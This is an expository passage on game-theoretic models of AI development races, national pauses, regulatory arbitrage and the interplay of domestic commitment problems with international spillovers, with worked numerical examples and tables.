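Adding teams usually increases the danger. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra risk hurts the team only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in five with five teams, compared with one in two with two teams. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity of 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

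When every team's capability is public, the risk of disaster depends on the size of the lead. The most capable team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety level to s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up stops trying to win once these payoffs are equal, so the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance.

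Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing sets its safety level for average circumstances, while one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, lowers its safety level to compete. It matters to this result that each team chooses only once, so no team can use what it learns to reward restraint or punish its absence.

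### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a disaster is no worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit in a model explicitly about two states. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything of economic value. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C if the winner loses control of its system. They assume that this happens 15% of the time if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and never if it paused.

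Racing while its rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. The parameter σ is called technological uncertainty, and the higher it is, the less extra speed or capability affects who wins. At σ = 0.1, a state that starts level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82% if it races while the rival pauses.

Two thresholds follow. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

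C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^−B)q − 1.

If the rival races, it does best to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

Some values show how far apart these can be.

| Situation | Both pausing is an equilibrium if C is at least | Both racing is an equilibrium if C is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capability, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal capability, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal capability, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
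| One state leads by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Two equal states competing for everything can sustain a joint pause only if a loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each state prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

When one state has a lead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because it has little other hope of winning. The danger therefore comes from the state behind, much as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

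Roussel and colleagues quote a common objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. Under the model's thresholds, this warning is correct for equal states over a wide range of C. But it applies to pausing alone, and a joint pause requires a much lower C.

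Somebody always wins in the model, even when both states "pause", so a mutual pause means that both develop superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. The model doesn't include a moratorium under which nobody builds it. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and summit declarations as evidence that governments' estimates of C are rising, though they accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. These sources show growing concern, but not how officials would weigh a loss of control against losing to a rival. The model also treats each state as a single player, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may choose differently.

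### Pacing and racing between firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let the players respond to each other over time. They model two profit-maximising firms, though they suggest in a footnote that the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

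Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. The pacing profile has different instructions for different positions:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead races to a chosen distance beyond safety, possibly zero, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it never stops.
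- Firms that are level advance together at speed g once they reach the safety line. If they are somewhat beyond the line they wait for safety, and if they are far beyond it they race.

The firm that is behind should race, since only the more capable firm's system creates risk and catching up therefore does no harm. If the follower slowed down, the leader would also have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to wait at all.

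The "effective hazard" summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety line, and it determines whether pacing, racing or both can last. Two firms that pace together instead of racing together give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, pacing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. If the hazard is above this higher amount, racing together is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two amounts, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria.

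In one example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that are level on the safety line each get 0.40 by pacing together, measured in units of initial profit, and 0.345 by racing together, so both prefer to pace. But suppose one firm has a small lead and its rival races whatever happens. If the leader slows down, it gets a short period of safety, then loses its lead and ends up in the same race. The leader races because slowing down would give it 0.340, while racing all along gives it 0.345.

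Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when risk grows steadily with the distance from safety, racing always remains an equilibrium at some levels of hazard, even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can. More safety research therefore doesn't guarantee that firms will stop racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, after a delay of L. A cheating firm can then gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. If the hazard is 0.9 at every distance from safety, and the other values are as above, pacing survives only if L is below about 0.6. At a hazard of 0.5, it doesn't survive any delay. The two models have different results because players use information differently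 in each. In a race decided by one choice, a team can use what it knows only to judge how reckless to be. In a long race, it can threaten to speed up if its rival does, but the threat works only if the team can see its rival's progress. The long race seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which release new models every few months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing itself encourages secrecy. If so, a race would gradually remove the visibility needed to end it.

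Firms can race even when all of them expect to lose from it. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates a 2025 model by Tan in which a disaster costs the leader and the follower the same amount, D, so D has no effect on the choice between leading and following. Suppose D is 10, the chance of disaster is one fifth, entering the race costs 1, and the leader takes three quarters of a prize worth 4 if all goes well. The leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower 1.2, so each firm would rather lead. This conclusion assumes that a firm faces the same chance of disaster whether it leads or follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader can reduce the danger by stopping.

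Stricter rules can do harm in these models. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can work faster by ignoring safety but may then lose everything they have gained. If ignoring safety makes them 1.5 times as fast, it is better for developers as a group when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely but tend not to. Above 78%, they work safely without being required to. A penalty on all risk-taking therefore does harm when the risk is low. Han and colleagues suggest letting developers choose whether to make a safety pledge and punishing only those who break one. However, a disaster in their model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt bystanders, especially in other countries, the 33% threshold would be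 lower.

### Evasion and enforcement across borders

Regulatory arbitrage weakens strict rules even when countries are not racing each other. In Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's account, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies may then leave the market, as Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

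Evasion is easier when another country profits from it. Suppose a rule costs a firm 10 a year and prevents harm of 30 a year, spread over the whole world. Moving to a laxer country to avoid the rule costs the firm 4 a year, so it saves 6. If the new host suffers a tenth of the harm, it loses 3. Any arrangement that gives the host between 3 and 6 in taxes, jobs or investment leaves both better off, while the rest of the world bears the other 27 of harm. Neither party has to be corrupt, although Lancieri and colleagues also describe cases of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which kept it from enforcing EU data protection law.

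The stricter country can respond by barring products that break its rules, wherever their makers are based. In the example, this works if the stricter country's market is worth more than 6 a year to the firm, so big economies can sometimes set rules for everyone. Lancieri and colleagues mention Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it. The threat can also fail. Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, and European customers went without them. A government that cannot bind itself may not accept that loss.

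Lancieri and colleagues see four possible global outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, they may harmonise their rules, one large market may impose its standard on the rest, or AI may split into separate national systems. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a choice between arbitrage, in which companies exploit the differences that governments tolerate, and fragmentation, in which governments insist on their own rules and break up the market. This could lead groups of like-minded countries to harmonise among themselves. For the near future, Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to act independently on issues such as computing power and training data and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. Their framework has no payoffs, so it can describe how each outcome might come about but can't show which is most likely. They base the forecast on their reading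 of events, such as the US executive order of January 2025 that withdrew earlier safety requirements.

### Whether weaker rules buy a lead

In the race models, a country moves faster by cutting safety and gains something by winning. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, disputes both points in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He says the case for giving up regulation to win the race depends on three assumptions: a lead will last, regulation slows developers down substantially, and arriving first with few safeguards makes a country safer overall.

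Abiri cites a public ranking of chatbots as evidence that leads in AI don't last. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and China $9.3 billion, so money alone didn't preserve the gap. Ideas also spread through published research, openly released models and people who change jobs. But the ranking is based on what users prefer, so it is weak evidence about military or scientific uses, and a small gap could still matter if AI systems speed up AI research.

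The evidence on whether regulation slows companies down is mixed. Abiri notes that China has binding rules of its own. The Chinese company Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, so rules can slow a company down. In Britain, the financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40% by letting firms test new products under supervision. Abiri also describes a model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime in which minimal regulation is never best for consumers, and strict regulation is best when foreign competition is strong. But he accepts that America's Dodd-Frank banking law imposed heavy costs, especially on small banks. Most of his evidence comes from finance, medicines and pollution, where regulators had decades to learn what worked.

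On safety, he argues that a country which removes its safeguards exposes itself first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons that small groups could build with AI, and eventually to AI systems that nobody controls. Because rivals soon gain the same capabilities, the country gets only a brief advantage in return for lasting dangers.

Others argue that a lead does matter. A report from the Center for a New American Security, which Abiri cites, argued that whoever first takes the lead in AI gains advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and military planning that compound until nobody can catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, although he has since backed a coordinated slowdown. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the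 Washington think tank ITIF, argues that foreign digital rules are already reducing investment in AI and fall mainly on American firms, which have paid 83% of all fines under the EU's data protection law. It adds that Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% of the world market within two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

The fines show who pays, but not how much investment the rules prevented. The jump in market share followed the release of a good product, and it fits ITIF's claim about regulation no better than it fits Abiri's claim that leads don't last. The argument about compounding advantages is harder to answer, because it concerns systems that may not exist yet, and past technologies may be a poor guide to them.

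In the terms used by Roussel and colleagues, much of this disagreement is about W, the harm a state expects from losing the race. If two equal states both put W below about 39% of the prize, then at σ = 0.1 a joint pause would be stable even if a loss of control only wiped out everyone's gains. Public statements suggest that the United States and China put W much higher. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", and Xi Jinping told senior officials in 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies.

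## Both problems together in a single round

A real government has to deal with its own firms and with other countries at the same time. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and Domestic Policy Credibility*, Conconi and Perroni (2003) model both relationships together, using two countries that tax pollution. They chose pollution taxes because governments had often promised tough environmental policies and then adopted much softer ones. In 2000, for example, truckers disrupted fuel deliveries across Britain for almost a month and forced the government to roll back fuel taxes.

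The two countries in the model are identical. Firms can make the same product by a dirty method or a cleaner, more expensive one, and a tax on emissions gives them a reason to choose the cleaner one. Some firms need special equipment for the cleaner method, and they decide how much to buy based on the tax they expect. Each government then sets its actual tax, after which firms decide how much pollution to avoid. Part of the remaining pollution harms the other country. The tax also causes political problems for the government because it falls more heavily on some people, such as rural households that use a lot of fuel, and the government has no practical way to compensate them.

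This model applies to AI by analogy, with the tax standing for the strictness of a country's AI rules and avoided pollution standing for safety work. The only spillover in the model is harm that crosses the border. It leaves out trade and racing, which both matter a great deal for AI. Firms in the model can't escape a strict rule by moving abroad, and neither country gains by being ahead of the other.

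### The four possible rules

The result depends on four quantities:

- H is the harm that one unit of safety work prevents worldwide.
- a is the share of that harm that would fall abroad.
- c is the political cost to the government of each point of strictness.
- f is the fraction of firms whose safety work requires sunk investment.

If firms expect a strictness of s, they do s units of safety work, which costs them s²/2. A country with strictness s, whose neighbour has strictness s*, then gets

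(1 − a)Hs + aHs* − cs − s²/2.

Two governments that could bind themselves and counted all the harm would choose the joint optimum, H − c. A government that can bind itself but counts only the harm at home chooses (1 − a)H − c.

A government that can't bind itself sets the rule after firms have invested. Firms with sunk investment will keep using their equipment even if the government relaxes the rule a little, so a small cut reduces safety work only at the other firms, a fraction 1 − f of the total. But the government still saves the full political cost of the strictness it gives up. It keeps cutting until (1 − f)[(1 − a)H − s] = c, so its rule is (1 − a)H − c/(1 − f).

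The table uses the invented values H = 100, a = 0.4, c = 20 and f = 0.5. The loss is how far each country's payoff falls below its payoff at the joint optimum. In this model, the loss equals half the square of the gap between the rule and 80.

| Problems present | Formula for the rule | Rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | H − c | 80 | 0 |
| Spillover only | (1 − a)H − c | 40 | 800 |
| Commitment problem only | H − c/(1 − f) | 60 | 200 |
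| Both | (1 − a)H − c/(1 − f) | 20 | 1,800 |

A promise of 40 doesn't last, even if firms believe it and invest accordingly. If the government then cuts the rule by one point, it saves 20 in political cost. If every firm responded by doing one unit less safety work, harm would rise by 60 and safety costs would fall by 40. That net loss of 20 would cancel the political saving, so the government would have no reason to cut. But only half the firms respond, so the net loss is 10 and the government gains 10 by cutting.

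The size of the government's first cut depends on how much of the firms' costs are sunk. Suppose equipment accounts for a quarter of the cost of safety work at the firms that need it. Those firms will keep using all of it until the rule has fallen by a quarter, so the government cuts from 40 to 30. If firms foresee this and invest for a rule of 30, the government then prefers 22.5. If they invest for 22.5, it prefers 20. It won't go below 20, because a further cut of one point would lose the country 20 at the firms that do respond, exactly what it would save in political cost. Firms that understand this expect 20 from the start.

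### Why the combined loss exceeds the sum

The spillover lowers the rule's strictness by 40 points and the commitment problem by 20, and together they lower it by 60. But the combined loss is 1,800, far more than the 1,000 that the separate losses of 800 and 200 add up to. Near the joint optimum, an extra point of strictness brings hardly any net benefit, because its costs nearly equal the harm it prevents. At a strictness of 20, an extra point brings each country a net benefit of 60 if both countries add it. The same reduction in strictness therefore does more damage when the rule is already weak.

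For the same reason, each remedy is worth more while the other problem remains. A treaty that makes both governments count harm abroad is worth 1,600 to each country if they can't bind themselves at home, and 800 if they can. A domestic commitment device in both countries is worth 1,000 to each without the treaty and 200 with it. Conconi and Perroni prove more generally that, in a single round, solving either problem leads to stricter rules and higher welfare even if the other stays unsolved. This result can change when the same governments and firms interact repeatedly.

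The result depends on safety work becoming steadily more expensive while each unit prevents the same amount of harm, which may not be true of AI. Suppose that only rules set at 70 or higher prevent a disaster, and that the disaster outweighs everything else. Either problem alone would then cause nearly all the damage, so a government that solved only one would gain almost nothing.

It is also unclear whether c should count as a real cost. Conconi and Perroni's optimum of 80 assumes that society is right to care about the unequal burden of the tax. Without that concern, the best rule would be 100. If c reflects only the lobbying power of a few AI companies, 80 is too lenient. Counting only the harm prevented minus the cost of safety work, the loss is then 1,600 when the rule falls from 80 to 40, 600 when it falls to 60, and 3,000 when it falls to 20. The combined loss of 3,000 still exceeds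 the sum of the other two by 800, as before.

One country can also gain by solving its commitment problem alone. If country 1 can bind itself to a strictness of 40 while country 2 stays at 20, country 1's payoff rises from 1,400 to 1,600 and country 2's rises from 1,400 to 2,200. In the prisoner's dilemma between two racing countries, by contrast, a country that bound itself to restraint ended up worse off. The results differ because a country in the pollution model loses no market or strategic position to a laxer neighbour. But country 1 would get only 800 if it alone bound itself to the joint optimum of 80, because it would pay for a lot of safety work that mainly benefits its neighbour.

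### How well the commitment problem fits AI

In Conconi and Perroni's model, the government relaxes the rule because some firms have prepared for it and will do most of their safety work anyway. In the earlier example of an untested AI product, the government relaxed the rule because the firm had not prepared. The European delay to the rules for high-risk systems looks more like the second case. The two cases call for different responses. When firms are unprepared, the government can reduce the pressure to relax the rule by getting them to prepare early. In Conconi and Perroni's pollution model, more sunk preparation increases the temptation to relax it.

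With the numbers above, the rule disappears once two thirds of firms have sunk investments. If the two governments count harm to each other, it lasts until the fraction reaches four fifths. Between those two values, there is a weak rule only if the governments have a treaty.

The value of f for AI is hard to estimate. Safety training that a developer has already built into a model resembles pollution equipment, because the developer has little reason to remove it when a rule weakens. A team of testers is different, because most of its cost is salaries and the developer can dismiss the team at short notice. Much safety work probably falls in between. For example, a developer that has built testing tools can run them cheaply, but running them still delays a release.

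The political cost matters as much as f. If c were zero, the government would have no reason to relax the rule after firms had invested, however many had sunk costs. A government could try to lower c by paying for part of the required testing. Conconi and Perroni warn that compensation can create bad incentives. If a government gives out free pollution permits according to past emissions, for example, firms have a reason to pollute more beforehand. Paying the AI firms least ready for a new rule would similarly give them a reason not to prepare.

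A lack of international cooperation can also cause a commitment problem at home. Chongvilaivan and Hur (2007), in *Time-Inconsistent Domestic Environmental Policies and Optimal International Environmental Arrangements*, study countries that differ in consumption, concern for the environment and technology. They find that without international collaboration, domestic environmental policy becomes discretionary and may be time-inconsistent. They also compare an agreement among governments with a central environmental authority. The agreement is better for the countries overall, but it doesn't always reduce pollution more efficiently, and conflicts of interest among the signatories may undermine it. If the same holds for AI, a government may break its promises partly because it has no agreement with its rivals, and stronger domestic institutions would be only part of the remedy.

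### When competition restrains a government

Both problems weaken the rule in the pollution model, but with capital taxes they push the tax in opposite directions. A government should keep capital taxes low to encourage saving, yet it is tempted to raise them once people have invested. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, trace this domestic half of the argument to a 1980 paper by Fischer. Competition between countries can restrain the temptation, because investors may take their money elsewhere.

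Kehoe (1987) used this in *Policy Cooperation Among Benevolent Governments May be Undesirable* to construct a counterexample to the common belief that cooperation among well-meaning governments is always good. In the model, capital moves freely between two countries. If the governments set taxes separately, each undercuts the other until neither taxes capital. If they set taxes together, people can't avoid the tax by moving their capital, so the governments tax it heavily after people have saved. People foresee this and don't save. Neither arrangement raises any money from capital, but people still save and invest when the governments compete.

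*Is partial tax harmonization desirable?* (Conconi, Perroni and Riezman, 2008) extends this to three countries and makes it costly to move capital. Governments have to raise a fixed amount from taxes on capital and work, so a tax on capital that doesn't discourage saving is useful. Suppose an investment of 100 pays back 150. People will save as long as the tax leaves them at least 100, so the best tax takes one third of the proceeds.

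Without an agreement, competition might hold the tax at 15%. If two of the three countries then set their taxes jointly, their rate rises to 25% and the outsider's rises to 20%. In the model, these three rates stay in the ratio 3 to 5 to 4 as long as people keep saving everything. All three countries gain, because people still save and governments can lower taxes on work. But if all three coordinate, they would take everything once people had saved, so people stop saving.

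The partial agreement works because some competition remains. If capital is so hard to move that the tax already stands at one third without an agreement, even a two-country agreement hurts everybody, including the outsider. At intermediate levels of capital mobility, the agreement can help or hurt. Conconi and colleagues conclude that fears of capital flight are a poor reason to oppose a tax agreement among a group of European countries, because the possibility of flight keeps those countries' taxes in check. They assume that the agreement itself is binding.

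The best-known case concerns inflation. Rogoff (1985), in *Can International Monetary Cooperation be Counterproductive*, models central banks that face the temptation Kydland and Prescott described, to create unexpected inflation. A central bank that does this alone is discouraged by the effect on its currency, which weakens, making imports more expensive and adding to inflation at home. If all central banks expand together, their exchange rates stay the same and the temptation grows. Because people foresee this, cooperation only leads to higher inflation. Frankel (1988) treats Rogoff's result as a qualification to the usual case for coordination. Coordination can reduce welfare if it makes a government less able to commit credibly against inflation.

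*Can International Policy Coordination Really Be Counterproductive?* argues that people commonly misinterpret Rogoff as showing that cooperation may do harm whenever a country has an inefficiency at home. In its model, central banks can affect employment because contracts fix wages or prices in advance. This domestic problem itself tempts them to gain at each other's expense, and every central bank does best to cooperate. A commitment problem at home therefore makes cooperation harmful only if competition is also restraining the temptation to break the commitment, as it restrains the taxation of capital.

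The scale from the pollution example shows roughly how strong that restraint has to be. Suppose the joint optimum is 80, spillovers pull a rule down by 40, and a temptation to tighten after firms have invested pushes it up by 30. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from the papers.) The rule ends up at 70, with a loss of 50. A treaty that removed the spillovers would leave it at 110, with a loss of 450. A domestic commitment device alone would leave it at 40, with a loss of 800. The treaty does harm whenever the downward pull is less than twice the upward push. If the push were only 10, the treaty would move the rule from 50 to 90 and reduce the loss from 450 to 50. A limited treaty can again do better than a complete one. With the original push of 30, reducing the pull from 40 to 30 would bring the rule exactly to 80.

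### The four combinations

Spillovers can also make rules too strict when strictness harms other countries. Fornaro and Romei (2026), in *Monetary Cooperation, Global Inflation Surges*, model many small economies whose central banks ignore their effect on one another. The banks may fight inflation too hard and cause an unnecessarily harsh global slump. An AI rule can similarly be too strict if most of the firms it burdens are foreign, because a government may give little weight to their lost profits or to the products they never develop.

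The next table combines the two directions of temptation with the two directions of spillover. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| | Spillovers make rules too lax | Spillovers make rules too strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Government is tempted to relax** | Reinforce. A testing deadline approaches, few firms are ready, and a rival country's developers are releasing systems without such tests. | Offset. A country that imports its AI sets very demanding tests at foreign developers' expense, then waives them when its own businesses want the products. |
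| **Government is tempted to tighten** | Offset. After a company has trained an expensive model, the government wants to make it license the model cheaply, but fears that the company will train the next one abroad. | Reinforce. After foreign companies have built data centres in a country, its government adds fees and requirements whose cost falls mainly on foreign shareholders. |

A government can be in more than one cell at once. It may be tempted both to weaken its safety tests and to take a larger share of the profits from data centres, while fear of foreign competition pushes it towards weaker tests and lower taxes. An agreement between countries on testing would then help with the first problem, but an agreement on data-centre taxes could make the second worse. The policies an agreement covers may therefore matter as much as the number of countries that sign it.

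A policy can also move between cells. After a serious accident, a government that had been tempted to relax its rules may want to tighten them. Foreign competition, which had been making the government's commitment problem worse, then restrains the tightening. That restraint isn't always welcome, because the accident may have shown that the old rule was too weak. Wanting to tighten is a commitment problem only if the new rule is stricter than the one the government would have wanted to promise in advance for the same evidence.

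Most of the AI safety rules in this reference belong in the upper left cell, where the pollution model applies. The cases that resemble Kehoe's mostly concern returns on investments that firms have already made. A treaty on safety tests could still create such a case if participating governments, knowing that firms had nowhere else to go, jointly imposed costs unrelated to safety.

### When weak rules abroad raise the cost at home

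In Conconi and Perroni's model, a country's best rule doesn't depend on its neighbour's. But governments often say they can't adopt strict AI rules while a rival has weak ones. The following extension, an illustration made for this reference, adds that pressure. The political cost c is 20, plus 0.1 for each point the foreign rule is below 80. Everything else stays the same, and each government still counts only the harm at home.

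If both governments can bind themselves, they start from rules of 40. Each faces a foreign rule 40 points below 80, so its political cost rises to 24 and it lowers its own rule to 36. Each cut raises the other government's cost a little more, and the rules settle at about 35.6. If neither can bind itself, both start from 20. Their political costs rise to 26, and because half the firms have sunk investments, every extra point of cost lowers the rule by two points. The rules fall to 8, then to 5.6, and settle at 5.

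| | Without the added pressure | With the added pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments can commit | 40 | 35.6 |
| Neither can commit | 20 | 5 |

The same foreign pressure therefore removes about a tenth of the rule when governments can commit and three quarters of it when they can't. Raising the reaction from 0.1 to 0.125 for each point would eliminate the rule where governments can't commit. Where they can, the reaction would have to reach 0.5.

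Commitment by one country also helps the other. If only country 1 can bind itself, its rule settles at about 33 and country 2's at about 10.6, roughly twice what country 2's would be otherwise. Country 2's institutions are no better, but its politicians face less pressure to relax the rule because their neighbour is stricter. This assumes that neither country gains a lead by being lax. If one did, country 1 might no longer want to hold its rule at 33.

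The value of 0.1 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one, though there is some evidence that the pressure exists. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a 2025 submission to the American government in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It also describes American pressure on allies to loosen their own rules, which could make strictness politically harder in those countries more directly than competition does. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, finds that the loudest advocates of the idea of an AI race with China have come mainly from the technology industry and the defence establishment. Both groups have their own interests in the argument, so their statements show that foreign competition is useful for opposing regulation, but not how much it changes what governments do.

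Voters seem less worried about falling behind. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. The survey forced people to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead, and it can't show how they would vote if China took the lead.

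An experiment in seven countries had similar results. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The preference for safety was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

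If c depended only on these voters, weak rules abroad might hardly raise it. But Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. Such people probably have more influence over regulation than the average voter. The experiment didn't vary how strict other countries' rules were, so it can't test the feedback directly.

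The survey suggests that the two remedies may differ in public support. Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. In China they preferred national rules, and in the United States they had no clear preference. Support for international over national rules is therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement would do most to reduce the spillovers. Americans strongly favour safety, however, and might support a domestic commitment to it.

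## Both problems together over repeated rounds

In the single-round pollution model, a government that breaks its word faces no later consequences because the model ends after that round. Real governments deal with the same firms and neighbours year after year. Solving either problem always helps in the single-round model, but when Conconi and Perroni let governments and firms repeat the round indefinitely, they found that a binding solution to one problem can make the joint optimum harder to sustain.

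### How firms and foreign governments punish a broken promise

Suppose both governments have promised the joint optimum, a strictness of 80 in the earlier example, and have kept to it so far. Firms expect 80 and have bought equipment to match. If one government now weakens its rule without warning, it gains for a year because it saves political cost, part of the extra harm falls abroad, and the firms with equipment keep doing much of their safety work anyway. The next year, firms in both countries expect weak rules from then on and buy less equipment, and the other government weakens its rule too. Both countries end up at 20, the strictness that the single round produced, and stay there, because a government whose firms expect 20 can do no better.

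The promise of 80 holds if the gain from cheating once is no larger than the losses that follow, with later years weighted by the discount factor δ. The lowest discount factor that is enough is

δ = gain from cheating once / (gain from cheating once + loss in each later year).

The next table applies this to the earlier example, where 40% of the harm crosses the border, the political cost is 20 per point of strictness, and half the firms need equipment. Equipment makes up a quarter of those firms' safety costs.

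| Problems present | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later year | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover only | 800 | 800 | 0.50 |
| Commitment problem only | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |
| Both | 671 | 1,800 | 0.27 |

A lower threshold means less patient governments can keep the agreement. With the spillover alone, the gain and the yearly loss are always equal in this model, so the threshold is one half no matter how much harm crosses the border.

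Adding the commitment problem lowers the threshold to 0.27, mostly because the punishment is much worse. A return to 20 costs each country 1,800 a year, while a return to 40 would cost only 800. Cheating is also less rewarding, because firms have already spent 400 on equipment when their government unexpectedly weakens its rule. They would have spent less if the government had planned a weak rule all along.

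Conconi and Perroni prove that a small commitment problem always lowers the threshold if there is any spillover. For instance, if a tenth of firms need equipment, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.46. A large commitment problem can raise it instead. Suppose the political cost is 50 per point, a fifth of the harm crosses the border, four fifths of firms need equipment, and equipment makes up four fifths of their safety costs. The threshold is then 0.56. The threshold rises because cheating saves a lot of political cost while most firms keep working, and the punishment can't be worse than having no rule.

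### Credibility at home and abroad

A spillover can also help a government keep its promises to its own firms. Let f be the fraction of firms that need equipment, κ the equipment's share of their safety costs, t the joint optimum, c the political cost per point and H the harm that a unit of safety work prevents. Conconi and Perroni show that a small spillover lowers the threshold if and only if f lies between κt/(κt + c) and 1 − c/H. With H = 100, c = 20 and f = 0.5, κ must be below 0.25.

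The value of κ limits how far a cheating government will cut. If κ is one eighth, the government stops at 70, because below that firms would start to leave their equipment idle. The temptation is modest, while the punishment takes the rule down to 60 even without a spillover. A small spillover makes both larger, but it adds proportionally more to the punishment. With κ at one eighth, the threshold is 0.27 without a spillover and 0.22 when a tenth of the harm falls abroad. The benefit disappears as the spillover grows, and at 40% the threshold is 0.28. Above the upper limit for f, the rule would disappear without cooperation, so a spillover adds to the temptation but can't make the punishment worse.

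Binding themselves at home would move governments from the last row of the table to the first, but that isn't necessarily a reason to avoid it, because the thresholds concern only the full joint optimum. Two governments that can bind themselves and have a discount factor of 0.3 can't sustain the optimum of 80, but the same threats would still let them sustain 64. If their cooperation collapses, they fall back to 40, while governments without a commitment device fall to 20. In this example, a device therefore works like insurance, lowering the payoff by 16 points when cooperation holds and raising it by 20 when it collapses.

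Conconi and Perroni add that governments might have a commitment device and choose not to use it. If cooperation broke down, each would then bind itself, so the threat would weaken from a rule of 20 to a rule of 40. In the example, the threshold becomes 0.46, still slightly better than the 0.50 that applies when both use the device from the start.

### Renegotiation

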